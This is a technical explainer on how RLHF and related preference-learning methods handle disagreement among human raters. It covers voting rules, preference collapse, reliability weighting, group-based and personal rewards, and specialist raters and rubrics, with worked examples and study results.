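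In the example with answers A, B and C, Nash learning without a KL limit always gives A, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Adding C to the comparisons no longer changes the outcome. If majorities instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. The proof replaces the curve of the logistic function with straight lines that lie above and below it. If policy X gives users an average value of u(X) and policy Y gives them u(Y), this shows that

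P(X beats Y) − 1/2 ≤ s · (u(X)/4 − ℓ·u(Y)), where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2) / s

Now let X be the Nash policy and Y the best policy for users within the KL limit. Y is one of the policies that X has to match, so X wins against it at least half the time and the left-hand side can't be negative. So u(Y)/u(X) can be at most 1/(4ℓ), which has the same minimum as before, 2.34 at s = 4.6. This bound doesn't depend on how often each pair appeared in the training data, as long as each pair has enough labels.

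The guarantee is about averages and doesn't protect minorities. With only two answers, Nash learning and RLHF both favour the one the majority prefers, so both would leave out the grant. Nash learning can also do worse than RLHF in particular cases. If A's supporters in the three-answer example would be almost as happy with B, while the others find A useless, RLHF's choice of B is better for the average user.

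A worst-case bound also shows little about typical data. The population with one eccentric user was built to make RLHF fail, and the failure depends on comparisons between the passable and eccentric answers being extremely rare. Developers often collect comparisons on answers from the model they are about to train, as Ouyang and colleagues did, in which case the excellent answer would be rare in the comparisons too. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from that starting model. They also analyse one prompt at a time, so their bounds don't cover errors in generalising from one prompt to another. Finding out how much users lose in practice would require measuring how much they value different answers.

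### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

The Borda count determines which answer scores highest, and the KL penalty strength β determines how often the policy gives the others. The ideal trained policy raises the odds among raters to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 a 60–40 split among raters became 98% for the majority's answer in the earlier table.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters leads the trained policy to give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, and that at 0.01, even a 51–49 split leads it to do so 98% of the time. A different set of raters could easily reverse a 51–49 split, which would switch the policy almost completely to the other answer.

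In an example from Slocum and colleagues, survey respondents choose the best way to reduce income inequality: 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reward model's scores reflected these shares, a policy that was equally likely to give each answer before training at β = 0.1 would afterwards recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

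They argue that this also makes models worse at solving problems. Suppose that 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, and that a particular problem can only be solved with coordinates. A model that kept the 60–40 split would try coordinates at least once in ten attempts 99% of the time. After training at β = 0.1, it would do so only 16% of the time.

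Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term preference collapse for cases where a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They attribute it to the starting policy, whose biases the KL penalty preserves. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B, but the starting policy gives A 99% of the time. At β = 1, training reduces the odds in favour of A from 99:1 to 66:1 (99 × 0.4/0.6), so the policy still gives A 98.5% of the time. This happens even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

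Here the policy neglects the majority's preference. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise B's share to 37%, and lowering it further would eventually make the policy give B almost always. A developer therefore can't avoid both problems by adjusting β alone, because a large β keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour and a small one makes it favour the majority's answer by a wider margin than the raters do.

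Xiao and colleagues looked for this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared how likely the starting model was to write each one. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains part of the gap in probability, because a text becomes less probable with each added word.

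That makes the result weak evidence about opinions. A model can express the same view in many ways, so the odds between two exact texts don't measure how often it expresses each view. The paper's remedy, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over sensible answers, reduced the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama at β = 1. But the answers became more than twice as long, and the paper's measure of diversity fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

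Other studies give more direct evidence that preference training makes output less varied. Xiao and colleagues cite a study in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%. Slocum and colleagues cite several studies that found less diversity after RLHF or DPO. In their own example, they asked a DPO-trained model for stories about a doctor and a family member, and it kept giving the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. Conflicting wishes among raters can't be the whole reason, since few raters care what a fictional doctor is called. The taste for familiar wording would also make output less varied.

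Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts to keep more variety. One part, with strength β, keeps the policy near answers that are likely under the starting policy. The other, with strength α, rewards variety. The exponent on the raters' odds is then 1/α instead of 1/β. If α = 1 and raters split 60–40 between two answers that were equally likely under the starting policy, the trained policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time.

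Raising a finished model's sampling temperature also gives users more variety, by making less likely words more probable. In the researchers' example this soon produced garbled words, while their method gave varied stories that were still readable. However, they got the best results with values of α between β and 1. They suggest this is because some disagreement is random error, and exaggerating the majority's preference helps to correct it. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dialogue data they used. If 40% of raters approve a dangerous answer about ibuprofen by mistake, the model should not give that answer 40% of the time.

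### Evidence that people accept different answers

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to measure how many good answers are left out by choosing a single winner. They recruited Malaysians from several ethnic groups and regions, and wrote prompts based on local online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work. Three language models each answered every prompt. Three participants judged separately whether each answer was acceptable, so they could accept all of them or none. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts.

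On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. The researchers call the additional answers a hidden consensus, because picking a single winner would discard them. For instance, when someone asked how to show solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

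The figure of 79% is less informative than it looks, because random acceptance would produce about the same result. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, each answer would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The number of answers participants accepted per prompt also fits this model quite well.

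| Answers accepted by one participant | Observed | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Two | 44% | 44% |
| Three | 26% | 27% |

Participants probably didn't answer at random, because many of the written reasons they gave for their judgements were coherent. But the counts alone can't show that people with different backgrounds accept different answers. They may only show that most of the answers were decent.

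Chua and colleagues also report that when they picked one winner per prompt, the answers in position A seemed dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although all three positions had similar support overall. Since 44 prompts had no unique winner, the tie-breaking rule may explain much of A's lead. An actual reward model gives the runners-up lower scores rather than discarding them, and they disappear from the output only if the developer optimises hard. The researchers didn't train a reward model, and they present the study as a diagnosis, not an estimate for Malaysia as a whole.

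Larger surveys give better evidence that populations differ. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that asked young Malaysians whether to keep the privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, or treat everyone equally. Overall, 49% of respondents favoured the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A developer who recruited raters mainly from one of these groups would find a clear majority for one view, even though young Malaysians overall are almost evenly split.

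PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting themselves, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. According to Chua and colleagues, it shows that people's preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. Some of that variation is probably this inconsistency within individuals, so not every difference between two participants reflects a difference between their countries. Differences between groups are more convincing when they persist in averages over many people, as they do in the Malaysian survey.

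### When one behaviour has to serve everyone

A developer might reply that a product needs one set of rules, so some people won't get what they want. A chatbot can't both refuse and answer the same dangerous request, and users would find it strange if its rules changed at random between conversations. A procedure that counts everyone equally can be a fair way to choose such rules, even if some people dislike the result. This fits the role Coyne describes, in which raters have some authority to decide on behalf of the public.

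Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A small group shouldn't get its way just because it cares intensely about spreading a conspiracy theory. Weighting ratings by intensity would also give people a reason to exaggerate.

This reply is stronger for questions of safety and policy than for matters such as length or level of detail, where a chatbot can give different users different answers without making anyone worse off, as long as it has some information about the user or asks.

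Pooling can also fail to pick a compromise. In the student example, the chatbot could add one sentence about the grant to its usual answer. Suppose well-off users value this version at 0.48, compared with 0.5 for the usual answer, and low-income users value it at 0.7. Its average value is 0.52, the highest of the three options. If raters always choose the answer they value more, though, it loses to the usual answer 80 to 20. Its Borda total is also lower, at 1.0 wins against 1.6, and Nash learning would reject it too.

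Sometimes a better compromise exists than any of the answers raters are shown. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent, to which both 1957 and 1963 are reasonable replies. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it. If raters see only answers with a single date, pooling will favour one of them. An answer that explains both dates might satisfy almost everyone, but it has to be among the answers that raters compare.

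## Methods that weight raters or preserve their disagreement

A developer who records which rater gave each label can give some raters more weight or keep the differences between raters in the reward, instead of just pooling the labels. A rater who often disagrees with the others loses influence if the developer weights raters by reliability, but gains influence if the developer tries to protect minority preferences.

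### What the raters are for

Which approach makes sense depends on the raters' role, which also affects the rest of the pipeline. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extension, in which raters extend the designers' own judgement; evidence, in which they provide evidence about facts or a community's views; and authority, in which they decide for the public. Under extension, designers may overrule any label they consider wrong, but under authority they have a reason to accept a verdict even if they disagree with it.

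| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Measure agreement between raters | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Neither check applies | Record the share of votes |
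| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check applies | Choose a voting rule on grounds of fairness |

Reliability weighting suits tasks where raters extend the developer's own judgment or provide evidence about facts, because there is a right answer that raters can get wrong. If raters report a community's views or decide on its behalf, weighting them by their agreement with one another removes part of what the developer wanted to learn.

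Coyne assigns questions about the dosage of a medicine to evidence about facts, and questions about whether song lyrics are offensive to evidence about a community's views. He assigns the question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy to authority. He leaves the chatbot's tone mostly to extension, since a company has some right to decide how its own product talks. Assigning tone to extension is debatable. Length was the most common reason for disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, and a company that wants to please each user would treat those split votes as information. The choice between these approaches can't be made from the labels, because it depends on what the company wants the product to do.

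Problems arise when different parts of a pipeline assume different roles for raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, which is reasonable if raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement. The same filter would defeat the purpose of a project that recruits varied raters to learn about harms its designers hadn't thought of.

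An overall preference can also mix several roles, since it reflects both facts and tastes. Coyne therefore recommends labeling each quality separately, with its own raters and its own way of combining their labels. He concedes that this takes more computation, and that someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The log-odds weights that let a pharmacist outvote four untrained raters require the developer to know how accurate everyone is. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate error rates from the labels alone. A simple version has four steps:

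1. Guess the better answer in each pair by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often they agree with the guesses.
3. Turn the scores into log-odds weights and take a weighted vote on each pair, which gives new guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

Suppose five raters judge the same 20 pairs. Two of them agree with the majority on 18 pairs each, and the other three on 12 each. A perfect record would give an infinite weight, so the developer adds one success and one failure to everyone's record. The two consistent raters then have a weight of ln(19/3) = 1.85 each, and the others ln(13/9) = 0.37. If the other three outvoted the consistent raters on the same two pairs, the weighted vote now favors the consistent raters on both, by 3.69 to 1.10. With those two guesses reversed, the consistent raters match the guesses on all 20 pairs and the others on 10, so the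 next weights are 3.04 and 0. After that, the weights and guesses stay the same.

The full method keeps a probability for each verdict instead of a single guess. It also replaces each rater's accuracy with a table of how often they give each label when a given verdict is true. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels with three possible verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The probability of a verdict t is proportional to

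f(t) × Π c(rater's label, given t), multiplied over all raters of the pair

where f(t) is how common the verdict is across the dataset and c comes from the rater's table. The method estimates f and c from the current probabilities, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats.

The tables show habits that a single accuracy figure would not. For example, a rater might call 60% of clear wins and 80% of real ties a tie, so a "tie" label from this rater is weak evidence. If the other labels gave A an 80% probability of being the better answer, and gave a tie and a win for B 10% each, this rater's "tie" label would lower A's probability only to 77%.

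The Dawid–Skene model has no term for the difference in quality between two answers, so it can count a mistake on a nearly equal pair as heavily as one on a pair where the better answer is obvious. Estimating each rater's choice sharpness s avoids this, because the chance of picking the better answer, σ(s · d), rises with the score gap d. A rater who picks the better answer 88% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2 has an s of 1, and one who does so 62% of the time has an s of about 0.24. At s = 1, the chance of a wrong choice is 45% for a gap of 0.2 but only 5% for a gap of 3, so a mistake on the wider gap lowers the estimate of s much more.

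Here too, the developer alternates between estimating each s with the scores held fixed and re-estimating the scores with each s held fixed. Doubling every s and halving every gap would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer also has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average s to 1.

### When two raters share a misconception

Both methods score raters against verdicts that came from those same raters. Suppose three raters judge ten pairs. Two of them always agree, and the third dissents on four. The majority vote follows the two, so they have perfect records. With one success and one failure added to each rater's record, the two each get a weight of ln(11/1) = 2.40, and the third gets ln(7/5) = 0.34. The weighted vote gives the same verdicts as the majority vote, so the procedure stops, and the third rater cannot change any of them.

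If the two share a misconception about drug interactions and the third rater was right every time, the weights should be reversed, with 0.34 for each of the two and 2.40 for the third. The method picks the wrong explanation because it assumes raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, one person making four mistakes is much more likely than two people making the same four. With each rater's accuracy set to the value that fits best, the votes are about 840 times as probable if the third rater was wrong as if the other two were. With 20 pairs and eight dissents, the ratio is about 700,000, so more data of the same kind makes the method favor the wrong explanation more strongly.

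The weighting also works against raters with unusual preferences. In the college example, a low-income student who judged ten questions about financial aid would disagree with the well-off majority on all ten. The student's weight would be ln(1/11) = −2.40, so each vote for an answer that mentions the grant would count against that answer.

Questions with known answers can remove this circularity, but they have to cover the subject on which raters make mistakes. Knowing the answers to the six undisputed pairs would change nothing. If the developer knows that the third rater was right on two of the four disputed pairs, all three raters have the same record, and the other two still outvote the third on the remaining pairs. If the developer knows that the third rater was right on three, the weights become 0.69, 0.69 and 1.61, and the third rater outweighs the other two on the last pair.

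Testing raters this way takes many questions if their accuracy is similar. Twenty questions are usually enough to distinguish a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time, but distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 150 questions per rater.

Outside evidence of skill can also help. If the third rater is a pharmacist, the developer can start from the pharmacist's labels instead of the majority's. The simple procedure then settles on weights of 0.34, 0.34 and 2.40. The same votes can therefore lead to opposite conclusions depending on the starting guess, so the developer needs evidence from outside the votes to trust one conclusion over the other.

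### Reliability weighting in trained models

Huang and colleagues tested their version on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO. The baseline weighted every rater equally. The reliability version took the most probable verdict on each pair, dropped the pairs it classified as ties, and gave the remaining pairs more weight in training if reliable raters agreed on them.

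The researchers measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of older GPT-4 models on two automated benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 tests general conversation and corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard uses difficult requests. Each cell shows the win rate with equal votes, then with reliability weighting.

| Data and method | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen | Arena-Hard, Qwen |
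|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% | 49.1% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 35.0% → 36.7% | 44.3% → 46.4% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
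| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 40.0% → 41.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% | 76.4% → 78.5% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 26.1% | 31.0% → 38.5% | 56.7% → 64.9% |

Reliability weighting helped in 22 of the 24 comparisons, but usually not by much. With DPO and IPO, the average gain was 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 on Arena-Hard. The largest gains came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where training with equal votes had badly damaged both models. Even with the weighting, those models did worse on Arena-Hard than without preference training.

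Part of the gain may come from removing contested pairs. The reliability method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by dropping the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence. For Llama with DPO, that alone raised the Arena-Hard result from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain. A closer test would drop the same number of pairs based on how the votes split.

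The HelpSteer2 results are also difficult to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The estimated reliability of these six invented raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which they take as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But some pairs have fewer labels than others, so the later positions cover only some of the pairs, and their reliability estimates may reflect how hard those pairs were.

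In MultiPref, which identifies raters, most reliability scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers traced the very low scores mainly to people who had labelled only a few pairs, so a developer who removed everyone with a low score would remove new raters as well as careless ones.

### Learning less from contested pairs

A developer can also leave the raters' weights alone and make training respond to how far they agree. Huang and colleagues do this with the entropy H of the weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

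½ · (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

where λ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement. With λ at 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The contested pair still has more than half the influence of the unanimous one.

For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, adding these weights to the reliability-based verdicts raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 37.5% to 38.3% and the Arena-Hard result from 45.4% to 46.6%. Without the reliability-based verdicts, the weights barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 result and lowered the Arena-Hard result below that of plain DPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing different winners and dropping ties.

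A margin instead raises the score gap that the reward model must reach. The loss becomes −ln σ(d − m), so the winning response has to lead by an extra m points to achieve the same loss. SimPO uses one fixed margin for all pairs, but a developer could set m to 2 for a unanimous vote and 0 for a 3–2 vote. The reward model would then need a gap of 5 on the unanimous pair and 3 on the contested one to bring the loss down to 0.05.

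Margins and weights both treat disagreement as a reason for doubt, and the model doesn't learn from either that some people preferred the losing answer. Training on vote shares keeps that information for each pair, as do the models developed by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which predict a spread of scores. None of these methods uses the raters' identities.

### Majority votes compared with keeping every rating

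*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how the handling of disagreement affects a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. The 1,761 answers had about three raters each, and raters differed on roughly 85% of them.

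The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, used DPO to train seven open models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 1. Every row except the first and last uses one training example per answer.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
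| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting discards information contained in raters' disagreement. However, keeping every rating also gave the models 5,475 ratings to learn from instead of 1,761, and the researchers don't describe a control for this. Raters were unanimous on only about 260 answers, so a lack of data may explain the poor result of the version that used only unanimous ratings.

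Averaging provides a better comparison because, like majority voting, it produces one rating per answer. It worked almost as well as keeping every rating and much better than voting. Voting probably did badly because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The majority vote was therefore often one rater's opinion, which is consistent with it performing almost the same as a single rater. A vote between two answers doesn't have this problem, so the 53% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary preference labels.

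Ali and colleagues also used these ratings to compare finer and coarser scales. Training on all five points lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for a yes-or-no version. DPO learns only which of two answers is preferred, so a finer scale may help by separating answers that would tie on a coarser one. But they made the coarser versions by converting the five-point ratings, and the yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

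These results concern the average toxicity of the output, as judged by another model. They don't show whether people in the minority liked the answers more. To protect a minority, the training method needs a way to represent what that minority wants.

### Separate rewards for groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a reward model for each group of raters and then improve the policy for whichever group it serves worst. The developer needs to know only the number of groups in advance. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model on its raters' labels, and repeats. This resembles Dawid–Skene, but a rater who consistently dissents ends up in another group instead of losing influence.

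Policy training then looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and makes a PPO update towards that group's wishes.

In the college example, well-off students value the usual answer at 0.5 and aid information at 0.4, while low-income students value them at 0.1 and 0.9. Without a KL penalty, MaxMin-RLHF would give aid information 44% of the time, for an average value of 0.46 in each group. Pooling never gives it, which leaves low-income students at 0.1. The best policy for the average student always gives it. MaxMin-RLHF stops at 44% because beyond that point the well-off students become the group with the lower value, even though always giving aid information would only reduce their value to 0.4.

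If the chatbot can also give the compromise answer, which has one sentence about the grant, MaxMin-RLHF would train it to give that answer about 65% of the time and the usual answer otherwise. Each group would then get 0.49. Neither pooling nor Nash learning uses this compromise.

*MPO* (2025) relates MaxMin-RLHF to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF amounts to choosing the weights least favourable to the policy. In the example with two answers, those weights are 8/9 for the well-off students and 1/9 for the low-income students, who make up a fifth of the population. Protecting the worst-off group can therefore give a minority less weight than weighting groups by size would.

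Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, using GPT-4 to simulate 60 raters in two groups with conflicting tastes. After four rounds, the method had assigned every rater to the correct group. An ordinary reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42% of the time when the first group was ten times larger.

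For three pairs of groups, the researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge how often each one beat the original model according to each group's preferences.

| Training | Win rate for the larger group | Win rate for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 53.7%, 55.9% | 52.0%, 54.0%, 52.6% |
| One reward, ratio of 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 54.0%, 56.0% | 45.1%, 46.0%, 45.0% |
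| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 54.5%, 57.8% | 60.0%, 56.0%, 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over a single reward model trained on the 10 to 1 mixture, without lowering the larger group's win rate. But the method appears to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of both groups, and its gain over a single reward model trained on equal groups is 2 to 8 points. Each win rate also has a standard error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts, so the direction of the results is more convincing than their size.

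Real groups are less uniform than simulated ones. Ali and colleagues compared gender, political and ethnic groups, and within each group, raters' chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44. A person's group is therefore a fairly weak predictor of that person's label.

The method also has to compare rewards across groups, but preference labels don't provide a common scale. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it would make the group look well served, and the algorithm would stop optimizing for it. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero, for instance by shifting each group's scores so that the starting model's answers average 0.

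Grouping raters by their labels can't reveal why they differ. People who wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets would label consistently and so form a group, and MaxMin-RLHF would protect their preference for a reassuring answer.

### Personal rewards and what they require

A personal reward model goes further and gives each individual a separate score for the same answer. One simple form adds a personal adjustment to a shared score:

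r_j(y) = r(y) + w_j · f(y)

Here f(y) lists features of the answer, such as its length or formality, and w_j is how much person j likes each one. Everyone's labels help train the shared part, and only the adjustment depends on one person's labels alone. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts each rater's judgement separately. As Coyne describes it, the developer then chooses which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions.

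Ali and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence at the level of groups. A model trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than one trained on men's. A model trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one trained on conservatives'. So the models picked up differences between their raters. But GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by one standard, and the researchers didn't ask whether conservatives preferred the model trained on conservatives' ratings.

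All these methods need records of who gave which label. A developer also needs several labels from each person, as Shirali and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Suppose a chatbot can answer two questions either briefly or at length, and raters split evenly on both. The raters may have no firm preference, or half may always want brevity and half always want detail. With one label per person, the data look the same in both cases. With two, a person's choices match half the time if raters choose at random, and every time if there are two camps.

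The number of labels limits how much a developer can learn about each person. Ali and colleagues' participants rated five answers each, and an estimate of a person's taste from five choices has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. MultiPref has roughly 200 labels per rater, which reduces the error to about 3.5 points, but only if every label reflects the same taste. Dividing a dataset among ten equal groups also leaves each group with a tenth of the labels, which makes random errors about three times as large.

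Personal rewards can also lead a policy to repeat users' mistakes back to them. Suppose 60% of users know that ibuprofen can interact with blood-pressure tablets and prefer an answer that warns them, while the other 40% prefer to hear that the combination is safe. At β = 0.1, with both answers equally likely at the start, a policy trained on the pooled labels would give the warning 98% of the time. A policy trained on personal rewards would almost always tell the 40% that the combination is safe. Pooling protects these users because most people are right. A developer can keep that protection by using each person's labels to adjust the length and tone of an answer, and a shared reward based on labels from raters who know the subject to determine whether it includes the warning.

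## Replacing general raters with specialists, written criteria and automatic checks

A reward for factual accuracy is only as reliable as whoever judges the facts. Instead of relying on general raters, developers can hire specialists, write down what a good answer must contain, have an AI model judge the answers, or check them with a program. All four methods can reduce the influence of uninformed votes. Checking with a program is the only one that doesn't depend on opinions at all, but it works on the narrowest range of questions.

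### Specialist raters

Hiring specialists changes who supplies the preference labels, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

In September 2025 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 generalist "AI tutors" and planned to increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* adds that the layoffs cut about a third of xAI's data annotation team and that the specialists were to cover fields such as science, finance, medicine and coding. Both articles rely on Business Insider for the layoffs. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI had paused the specialist hiring by June 2026, though this comes from a small investment site.

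Firms that supply credentialed contractors have grown quickly. One of them, Mercor, had annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to the Turkish news site bianet. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. These contractors also write prompts and grade single answers, so the revenue figures don't show how much of the work is choosing between two answers.

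For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people compared 40,476 pairs of answers. Software engineers judged code, people with relevant degrees judged science and mathematics, and fluent speakers judged 13 languages other than English. General raters judged the remaining 46% of pairs.

Three to five people scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number.

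This procedure can discard the very judgments a developer hired specialists to provide. Suppose three chemists and two pharmacists compare the ibuprofen answers, and a positive score favours the reassuring one. The chemists give scores of 2, 2 and 1, and the pharmacists each give −3. The plain average is −0.2, which rounds to a tie, but the procedure discards the pharmacists' scores as outliers and records a 2.

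The filtering also makes the agreement figures hard to interpret. Cohen's κ, weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.890 for HelpSteer3 and 0.878 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2. But Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, got only 0.389 from HelpSteer2's individual helpfulness scores before filtering. This comparison is rough because those raters scored each answer separately. Within HelpSteer3, the specialists did not agree noticeably more than the general raters. κ was 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages.

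The researchers trained reward models on different parts of the data, always starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the models on two benchmarks where the task is to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general only | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, science only | 78.4% | 68.9% |
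| HelpSteer3, code only | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, other languages only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The best models beat the HelpSteer2 model by about five points on each benchmark, but specialist knowledge probably doesn't explain this. The HelpSteer3 dataset is more than four times as large as HelpSteer2, and the models trained only on science or code did no better overall than the one trained on general raters' labels. The model trained on engineers' labels even scored lower on JudgeBench's coding questions (54.8%) than the one trained on general raters' labels (59.5%). The researchers suggest this is because they instructed the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark tests only whether the code works.

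They then trained a chatbot against three of the reward models. On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, its score rose from 62.4 to 80.7 with NVIDIA's older reward model and to 87.0 with the one trained on the three English parts of HelpSteer3. The English reward model was also strongly biased toward long answers. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. AI judges also tend to score long answers higher, so some of the gain may reflect this shared bias.

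Using specialists reduces how much laypeople dilute expert judgment. But the developer still averages the specialists' ratings, which dilutes the judgment of a specialist who knows more than the others and disagrees with them.

### Written criteria

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a particular prompt should do or avoid. An expert or an AI model writes it, and a grader marks each item as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward with a weighted average:

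reward = Σ w·c / Σ w, summed over all items

Here c is 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfall items are worded so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

A pharmacist might write the following rubric for the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is the short, reassuring one, and answer B warns of the interaction and suggests asking a pharmacist.

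| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
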